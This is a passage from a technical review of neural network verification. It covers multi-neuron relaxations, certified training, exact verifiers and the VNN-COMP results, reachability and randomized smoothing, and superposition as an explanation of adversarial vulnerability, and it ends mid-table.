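Joint constraints make a large difference in deeper networks. Singh and colleagues took an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, allowed each pixel to change by 0.015, and calculated the volume of the box that contains all possible outputs. The volume was $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ when they constrained neurons one at a time, $5.1 \times 10^7$ with pairs and $3.0 \times 10^5$ with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so these volumes exaggerate the improvement. On average, each side became about 5 times shorter with pairs and 8 times shorter with groups of three. Roth reports that k-ReLU certified 506 sets of inputs on a network of this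 size, compared with 316 for an earlier single-neuron method.

Larger groups would give tighter bounds but soon require too much computation. A group of $k$ unstable neurons has $2^k$ on-off patterns, and the verifier must find the smallest convex region that covers all of them. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates this region instead of computing it exactly, so it can use many overlapping groups of three to five neurons. It also extends the method to activations other than ReLU. It certified up to 14% more images than earlier methods for ReLU networks and up to 30% more for sigmoid networks, and it could handle a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons.

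Relaxing more neurons jointly does not always help, because the extra constraints take time to compute. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choose only two or three neurons at a time, favouring those whose loose bounds seem to do the most harm. They gave the resulting bounds to an exact verifier as a starting point and tested it on 344 questions about the robustness of small MNIST networks. With a limit of just under four hours per question, the verifier solved 301, compared with 202 when it started from single-neuron bounds and 94 when it first computed joint bounds for nearly every neuron. Computing joint bounds for nearly every neuron did work best on one of the six networks, where it solved all 36 questions and the selective method solved 29.

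### Why whole layers are not enough

A verifier with unlimited computing time could relax all the neurons in a layer jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even this relaxation does not always give exact bounds, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

Their example again has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, between −1 and 1. The two neurons in its first layer output

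$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(-a - 1.5b - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(-a + 1.5b - 0.5),$$

and the rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, using two more ReLUs for each absolute value. The lowest possible output is 1. If either neuron is off, its own term equals 1. If both are on, their outputs add up to $-2a - 1$, which is at most 1, so the two terms add up to at least 1.

The input $(-1, -1)$ produces activations $(2, 0)$, and the input $(-1, 1)$ produces $(0, 2)$. Any convex region that contains both activation points must also contain the point halfway between them, $(1, 1)$. No input produces this point, and the midpoint of the two inputs, $(-1, 0)$, gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. But a verifier that works layer by layer has to allow for $(1, 1)$, where the network's output would be 0. Constraints from later layers can't remove the point, so the verifier's lower bound is at most 0.

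If an output above 0.5 counts as safe, the network is always safe, but no verifier of this kind can prove it. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 but leaves the bound at or below 0. Mao and colleagues show that for any flat-sided set of inputs and any size of error, some network has bounds that are off by at least that much. Rescaling the output does not fully explain this result, because the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true values.

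Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't remove the barrier either. Relaxing all the layers as one block would be exact, but it would require solving the original problem. If each block can cover only a fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues can construct a network on which the method fails. They take a network like the one above and insert layers that pass values on unchanged, until no block is long enough to connect the two parts that matter. They call this result the universal convex barrier. It also applies to sigmoid networks. They have formalised all their proofs in Lean, so a computer can check every step.

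One of their two remedies is to rewrite the network so that it computes the same function but is easier to bound. They prove that a suitable version always exists if the verifier relaxes whole layers jointly, whereas the example of the maximum shows that single-neuron relaxation has no such guarantee. But their general construction adds neurons that clip the output to its exact range, so an engineer would already need to know the range that verification is meant to find.

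The other remedy is to divide the set of inputs into pieces and bound each piece separately. In the example, dividing the square according to which of the two neurons are on gives four pieces. The first layer is linear on each piece, so the point $(1, 1)$ no longer appears. The lower bound is 2 where both neurons are off and 1 on each of the other pieces, which gives the correct minimum of 1. This always works with enough pieces, but $n$ unstable neurons can require up to $2^n$ of them, so exact verifiers that split cases this way have to keep the number down. In the worst case, relaxing whole layers never requires more pieces than relaxing single neurons, and for some networks it requires exponentially fewer.

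For premise 3, this means that bounds on single neurons always combine into a valid bound on the whole network, but that bound can be too loose to settle whether the network is safe. Bounds on single neurons leave out the dependence between neurons. In Singh and colleagues' example, an analyst can know the exact ranges of $s$ and $t$ and still not know that the two can't be high together. Joint relaxation recovers some of this information, but a convex region that contains $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ must also contain $(1, 1)$, even when that point is impossible.

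### Training networks to be easy to certify

These theorems show that some networks are impossible to bound tightly, but a designer can try to avoid such networks. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper limit on the loss over the whole set of images, and trains the network to reduce that limit rather than the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack. The network then learns weights for which the relaxation is fairly tight. In Salman and colleagues' table, the triangle left 17.2% of digits uncertified for the network trained this way, close to the true figure of 14.5%.

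This approach has some theoretical support. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as one likes and has interval bounds equally close to the true range. The impossibility results concern exact bounds, so they don't rule out networks whose bounds are good enough. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that training will find it.

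Results on MNIST are very good. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods at ε = 0.1. One of them, TAPS, combines certified and adversarial training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
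| Interval bounds | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |

TAPS gives 0.31 points lower ordinary accuracy than adversarial training, but it yields a proof of robustness for nearly every digit that survives the attack. The adversarially trained network may be just as robust, since it withstood the attack slightly better, but the verifier could not prove it. The figure of about 0% is rough because it rests on only ten digits, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

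Networks trained to be certifiable lose much more accuracy when they must withstand larger changes. Salman and colleagues trained their 200-neuron network this way at several values of ε. At 0.1, its ordinary accuracy was 95.9%, and 82.8% of digits could be certified with the triangle. These figures fell to 84.3% and 62.5% at 0.2, and to 60.8% and 39.8% at 0.3. Larger networks and newer methods do better, but Baader and colleagues still describe a wide and poorly understood gap in accuracy between certifiable networks and ordinary ones.

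The best training methods that Baader and colleagues surveyed all build on interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, even though tighter relaxations describe the network more accurately. One explanation is that tighter relaxations produce a loss that is harder to reduce, because it can jump or respond too sharply when the weights change slightly. Interval bounds avoid this, but training with them strongly favours narrow ranges throughout the network, which limits what it can learn. Mao and colleagues suggest that *PRIMA*-style joint relaxations might allow more accurate networks, but leave practical training methods to future work.

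On harder image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improved on earlier methods by training a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one, though this took more computing. But the paper states that for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the usual limit in tests of attacks, the best methods limit the network's Lipschitz constant.

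The networks in these tests are also small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice by using a seven-layer convolutional network. On Tiny ImageNet it sets ε to 1/255, a change of one brightness level in each pixel.

Certified training can therefore make premise 3 true of a network if the designer plans for it from the start and accepts some loss of accuracy. It doesn't help someone judge a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

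## Analysing the full input or state space instead

A verifier that relaxes neurons can fail to certify a safe network. Given enough time, a complete method either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. Engineers can also track every state that a vehicle steered by the network could reach, or run the network many times and draw statistical conclusions from its outputs. All these methods test premise 1, that nobody can search the full space of inputs and faults, which is false for some small networks.

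### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried this was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

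Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft. Even if none had gone wrong, this would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2 in a million encounters of the same kind go wrong. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove ten properties for every input in a stated region. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in certain situations.

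Linear programming can check a property for any one pattern of on and off neurons, but 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by postponing the choice of whether each neuron is on or off. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and at first doesn't require the output to be the ReLU of the sum. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. Reluplex then picks a neuron whose output is not the ReLU of its sum, corrects one of the two values, and repairs any linear constraints that this breaks.

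If Reluplex has to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off. Each case narrows the possible sums of other neurons, which makes many of those neurons stable. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, they could eliminate the rest.

They proved the first property, which concerns distant and slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks. Each proof took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, and the program ran out of time on the other four networks. Another property took 11 hours to test and turned out to be false. The network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. People still have to decide whether a property is the right one to verify. A third property failed in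 35 networks, but the experts judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered most of them in less than three seconds. Some of this speedup comes from GPUs, which Reluplex did not use.

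These proofs apply only when every neuron works. At two seconds per query, a verifier could check a network with each of its 300 neurons removed in turn in ten minutes per property. Checking every pair would take about 25 hours, and every set of three about 100 days. For networks this small, a verifier could therefore check every input in the region with a few crashed neurons, and give exact answers instead of Fep's loose upper bound.

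### Why exact verification is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding an input that breaks a property is NP-complete. They did this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must be true, and the task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

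$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if the inputs satisfy every clause, so anyone who can determine whether the network's output ever reaches $n$ has solved the puzzle. (Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

Proving a property means showing that no input breaks it, which makes the problem coNP-complete. As with the average error under random crashes, no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, but one may still be fast on particular networks. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each, and four programs solved them all.

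### Splitting by input or by neuron

The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a bound on the network's output over the whole input region. If the bound is too loose to settle whether the property holds, they divide the problem into smaller cases, bound each one, and divide again only those that remain unsettled. They also run the network on suspicious inputs to look for one that violates the property.

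The earlier network $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, shows how much the choice of split matters. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output, although the true maximum is 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.01.

Splitting by neuron takes two cases. The output is $x_1$ if the neuron is on and $x_2$ if it is off. Neither can exceed 1, so the proof is complete.

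Splitting by input means dividing the square of possible inputs into smaller squares. With four quarters, the bound is at most 1 everywhere except in the quarter where both inputs are large, where it is 1.25. Dividing that quarter again lowers the bound to 1.125, and each further round halves the excess over 1. After six rounds, there are 19 squares and the bound is 1.008. But no number of rounds would prove that the output never exceeds 1.

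Input splitting does better than neuron splitting when a network has few inputs and many unstable neurons. Splitting on $u$ unstable neurons can produce $2^u$ cases. Halving the range of each input once gives $2^d$ pieces for $d$ inputs, which is only 32 for ACAS Xu, even if hundreds of its neurons are unstable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the same step would give $2^{3072}$ pieces. Small changes to an image also usually leave most neurons stable, which favours splitting by neuron.

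Wang and colleagues built their verifier, Neurify, for such networks. It splits first on the unstable neurons that seem to influence the output most. On average, it was 20 times faster than an earlier program that halved input ranges, and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. Part of this speedup comes from tighter relaxations.

Current verifiers combine input splitting with neuron splitting. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs in small problems and neurons in larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. α,β-CROWN bounds the neurons on a GPU, adjusts the relaxations to tighten the bounds, and then splits the problem into cases. The final guarantee covers a whole region of inputs, but the verifier derives it from bounds on individual neurons. The tightness of these bounds largely determines how many cases it has to examine.

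The amount of computation needed therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. One of the competition's benchmarks, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

### Following a system over time

Katz and colleagues' proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes verifying a network from verifying a control system that contains one, where the requirement concerns the states of the vehicle or machine. In symbols,

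$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t, N(x_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $N(x_t)$ is the network's command, and $f$ describes how the vehicle responds.

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states. At each step, it bounds the commands the network could give for those states, then uses those bounds to compute a simple shape that contains every state the vehicle could reach next. If the shape does not overlap the unsafe region, the analysis repeats the step with the shape as the new set of states. The shape usually includes some states that the vehicle can't reach, and the next step starts from those states too.

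Suppose $x$ is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, and the network's command is

$$N(x) = -\tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(-x) = -\tfrac{x}{2}.$$

If the command adds to $x$, the car halves its distance from the centre at every step. The table shows what two methods can prove about a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre.

| | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
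|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.5 m | ±0.001 m |
| Interval bounds | ±1.5 m | ±58 m |
| Zonotopes | ±0.75 m | ±0.056 m |

Interval bounds lose the link between the state and the command, so they include the case where a car 1 metre to the right steers another half metre to the right, although the network always steers back towards the centre. A zonotope is a shape that preserves most of this link by describing each quantity with a linear formula in shared variables. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that CORA passes a zonotope through a neuron by replacing the activation function with a straight line plus a range of possible error. In the example, these errors make the final range 58 times too wide, but it is still narrow enough to prove that the car stays in its lane.

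Branch and bound helps here too. If the analysis treats cars that start left of the centre separately from those that start right of it, both neurons are stable and the zonotope gives the true range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound in a verifier called CLIPPER, tested on 12 problems from nine control systems. CLIPPER solved two problems that CORA could not, including one with an aeroplane that has 12 state variables, among the largest in the set. CORA was faster on some of the others.

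Another way to stop errors building up is to prove something about a single step. An engineer looks for a set of safe states that the vehicle can never leave in one step. If the vehicle starts in the set, it stays safe for ever. A benchmark called cersyve contains 12 questions of this type, each covering every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Three programs answered all of them in 2026. The required properties held in half the cases and failed in the rest.

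Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the vehicle. Two programs also solved all 80 questions about the stability of a quadrotor, but that benchmark models the quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate the real equations of motion.

These methods need a small number of state variables, but a camera supplies thousands of pixels. One solution is to place an image generator in front of the network. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, the generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can treat the pair as one network with five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 verification problems, each covering small ranges of the five numbers, in networks of up to 68 million parameters. The proofs apply only to pictures the generator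 can draw, which may not include every scene a real camera would see.

### Testing from the outside

Random testing needs no access to the weights and works on a network of any size. But as with the simulated encounters, the limit it puts on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

Digital images have a finite number of brightness levels, so one can in principle test every image near a given one. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) searches a region in small steps and carries the analysis from layer to layer to reduce the work. If the steps are small enough that no misclassification can lie undetected between neighbouring points, the search finds one whenever it exists. But Huang and colleagues admit that searching in the smallest possible steps is impractical.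 Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can move up or down by at most one brightness level, there are $3^{784}$ images to test, or about $10^{374}$.

SobolBox, another program in the 2026 competition, tests a network using only its inputs and outputs. It spreads test points evenly over the input region and then searches near the highest and lowest outputs. It worked well on networks with few inputs, answering 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions and all 92 questions in two benchmarks with two and four inputs. On a benchmark with 30 inputs, it found only 203 of the 662 violations, while a simple program that used the network's gradients found all of them. SobolBox also reports that a property holds if its search finds no sign of a violation, although this doesn't prove the property. It gave two wrong answers on the image-generator benchmark.

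Randomized smoothing, by contrast, gives a guarantee that covers every small change to a particular input. The guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the classifier $f$, not to $f$ itself. To classify an image, the smoothed version adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose that $f$ chooses class $c$ for a fraction $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the fraction falls to

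$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This remains above one half, so the smoothed classifier's answer can't change, as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The distance $r$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $f$ gives the same answer on all 10,000 noisy copies. Then $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 0.80. If $f$ gave the same answer on 100,000 copies, the distance would only rise to 0.95.

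In a large image, this distance allows very little change to each pixel if they all change. For a 28-by-28 image, a distance of 0.80 allows every pixel to change by 0.029, or about seven brightness levels. For a colour image with 150,528 inputs, it allows each input to change by about half a level. More noise would increase the distance but make the images harder to classify.

Smoothing works with any classifier that tolerates noise, however many neurons it has, but the user must run the classifier many times for each answer. The certificate relies on a sample, so it has a small chance of being wrong. It also does not show which part of the network limits the distance.

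### The largest networks so far

The annual competition gives the best picture of how far exact verification can go. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came a close second with 3,108. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

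| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | What each question covers | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | A region of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | The whole input square | 32 of 32 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |
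| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers covered the whole input square of a lattice network with 67 million parameters, because it has only two inputs and a structure that suits fast algorithms, but they had difficulty with transformers about a thousand times smaller. The percentages also depend on how the organisers chose the questions, since some benchmarks leave out the easy ones.

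For images, the proofs are local and sometimes cover extremely small changes, such as camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre in the MetaRoom benchmark. Larger regions are harder, even for networks trained to be certifiable. On six such networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN could not resolve 2,994 of 60,000 questions in 1,000 seconds each.

A verifier can also contain bugs. The organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN, because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so a program that always answered "safe" would also have scored well. ACT lost points for incorrect results elsewhere, another reason to doubt its perfect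 score. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that another program can check.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard programs must fit a network's weights and relaxations on one GPU, and adapt methods from the training of large models to spread the work over several. Better relaxations also help. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, answered many verification questions about transformers that earlier methods could not, and their method's advantage in computing output ranges grew with the network's depth.

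### The distance to frontier language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is one of the closest attempts to verify a real language model. It tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent an eight-token text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method verified 20 of 50 samples. This was not a strict proof, because it relied on a safety margin chosen by experiment. Doubling the estimated error removed every false claim that the tests could detect, but other inputs might need a larger margin.

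The largest current language models have trillions of parameters, around ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, and accept far longer texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible texts of eight tokens and about $10^{4701}$ of 1,000 tokens.

Text also lacks a natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. Most points close to a text's numerical representation do not correspond to any text, while a paraphrase may be far away. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that nobody has developed adequate mathematical models of tokens and changes in meaning, and that exact solvers still work only for small networks. It nevertheless predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

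The competition's safeNLP benchmark works around this difficulty by verifying a small classifier instead of the language model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. Two programs resolved all 1,080 cases. In 662 of them, the classifier made a mistake somewhere in the box, though some of these mistakes may occur at points that no sentence produces. In the other 418, the programs proved that the classifier is correct everywhere in the box, but a new paraphrase could fall outside it.

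### Whole-space and neuron-level methods compared

Premise 1 is false for networks like ACAS Xu, where a verifier can exactly analyse wide regions of a five-dimensional input space. It still holds for image classifiers, where proofs cover only inputs close to particular images, and for frontier language models, where even those local proofs are infeasible. Testing a network from the outside works at any size, but its conclusions are statistical. The table compares these methods with the neuron-level ones.

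| Method | Disturbance covered | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network reached | Shows the cause of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole-space** | | | | | |
| Exact verification | All inputs in a region | Exact answer, if it finishes | Up to exponential in inputs or unstable neurons | 138 million parameters, near single images | Gives a failing input, but no explanation |
| Reachability analysis | All starting states in a set | Proof for the modelled vehicle | Grows with state variables, steps and network size | Small controllers, with up to about 12 state variables | Shows when the vehicle might become unsafe |
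| Random testing | Inputs like those tested | Statistical limit on the failure rate | One run per test | Any network that one can run | Gives a failing input, if it finds one |
| Randomized smoothing | Small changes to one input | Very likely correct, for the smoothed model only | Thousands of runs per input | Any classifier that tolerates noise | No |
| **Neuron-level** | | | | | |
| Worst-case failure bounds (Fep) | Any choice of a given number of failed neurons, on any input | Proof, but often too loose to use | One pass through the weights | Useful mainly for shallow networks | Shows which layers are most exposed |
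| Random-failure formulas | Rare, independent crashes | Estimate | About one run per input | Image classifiers | Shows each neuron's influence |
| Ablation | The removals tested, on the inputs tested | None | One run per removal and input | 72 billion parameters | Identifies critical neurons, but can miss groups |
| Neuron sensitivity | The attacks or noise tested | None | A few runs per input | Image classifiers | Suggests neurons to examine |
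| Neuron coverage | None directly | None | One run per test | Language models | No |
| Neuron-wise relaxation | All inputs in a region | Proof or no answer | From one pass to many linear programs | More than 100,000 neurons | Shows where the bounds are loose, not why the network fails |

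## Whether the neuron is the right unit

When a network's inputs change but all its parts still work, premise 4 depends on whether the things the network represents, and the ways they go wrong, correspond to individual neurons. Researchers have long doubted this correspondence, but several 2026 studies defend it.

### Two features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent two features with strengths $a$ and $b$. It could give each feature its own neuron, or it could mix them:

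$$n_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Mixing loses no information, because the next layer can recover $a$ as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt2$. But both neurons now respond to both features. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

The table shows what the next layer recovers when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

| | Recovered $a$ | Recovered $b$ |
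|---|---|---|
| Both neurons work | 1 | 0 |
| $n_1$ crashes | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $n_2$ crashes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing either neuron damages both features. Without $n_2$, nothing distinguishes the two features, because $n_1$ is about 0.71 whichever one is present. Sensitivity scores also fail to separate them, because raising either feature by 0.1 moves both neurons by about 0.07. An analyst could separate the features by taking the sum and difference of the activations.

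Mixing does not make the layer more fragile on average. If each feature had its own neuron, crashing one neuron would lose $a$ completely, and crashing the other would cause no error in this example. The squared error averaged over the two crashes is 0.5 with or without mixing.

The activation function discourages mixing features in this way. A ReLU can't output a negative number, so $n_2$ would be 0 whenever $b$ exceeded $a$. Arora and colleagues therefore describe neurons as a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them. The down-projection, which combines a layer's neurons into the token's vector, has no such function applied to each coordinate of its output. Most of Qin and colleagues' critical units were outputs of this kind, so there is less reason to expect each of them to represent one thing.

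### Three features in two dimensions

In the mixed layer, there are still as many neurons as features. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120° apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad f_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

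The layer's activations are $h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3$. To read the first feature, the next layer multiplies $h$ by $f_1$ and gets

$$f_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU can remove it when only one feature is present, but not when several are.

| Features present | Values read | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
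| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This arrangement works well if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of inputs. That share rises to 50% if each feature appears in half of all inputs.

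Someone who chooses the input can produce the rare combinations on purpose. Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1, spread perfectly evenly over 20 dimensions. An attacker who may change the features by a total distance $\epsilon$ can then shift the value read for any one of them by up to

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (f_i \cdot f_j)^2} \;=\; \epsilon\,\sqrt{100/20} \;\approx\; 2.2\,\epsilon.$$

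If no directions overlapped, the limit would be $\epsilon$. The other 99 features account for 80% of the total squared change in the best attack, or less than 1% each on average. Ranking features by how much each changed would reveal very little about why the attack works.

### Adversarial examples as interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that such interference is a cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. This would explain why the changes to an image look like noise, because the attacker nudges many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. It would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since a network with less overlap has room for fewer features.

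They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them with a layer of ReLUs. In networks of this kind, sparser features lead to more superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of them, reducing the share of features present in each input from 100% to 10%. To measure superposition, they added up the squared weights and divided by the number of hidden units, which gives roughly the number of features per unit. (The paper prints the number of features in the denominator, which would give 1 instead of 5 for a network that represents all 100.)

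The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to an attack that could change the input by 10% of its average length. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, possibly because each feature then interferes with only one other.

Gorton and Lewis also trained the same networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made them more robust and reduced the number of features per unit. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

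Neither experiment changes superposition alone. Making features sparser also changes the inputs used in the test, although Gorton and Lewis expect this to work against their result. Adversarial training changes many things about a network, so it could increase robustness and reduce superposition through separate changes.

The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker because nobody knows its true features. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately, as one would expect if those networks contained less superposition.

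Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the autoencoder's error, but a robust network may ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary along fewer directions and are easier to rebuild. They also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference could cause the increase, but an autoencoder may also need more features for any activations unlike those it learned from. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 directly, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability.

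### Predicting the attack from the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a case where the feature directions are known. A classifier scores class $c$ by taking the dot product of its last activation vector and a weight vector $w_c$, so $w_c$ is the direction for that class.

They first built a linear network whose inputs contained evidence for $k$ classes, where the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this evidence through $m$ numbers. When $m$ equalled $k$, each class got its own direction and all 1,000 attacks failed, because the only way to change the answer was to change which class really had the most evidence. With $m$ fixed, adding classes made the network steadily less robust.

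The best small change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the $m$ numbers. The changes that PGD found pointed in nearly this direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network, the formula is simply the slope of the gap between the two scores, and PGD climbs slopes.

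The transfer results are more informative. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, only 5% of attacks made for one network fooled a second network trained from a different random start. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that changes the prediction from truck to car also shifts the scores of the other eight classes. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted these shifts.

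| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
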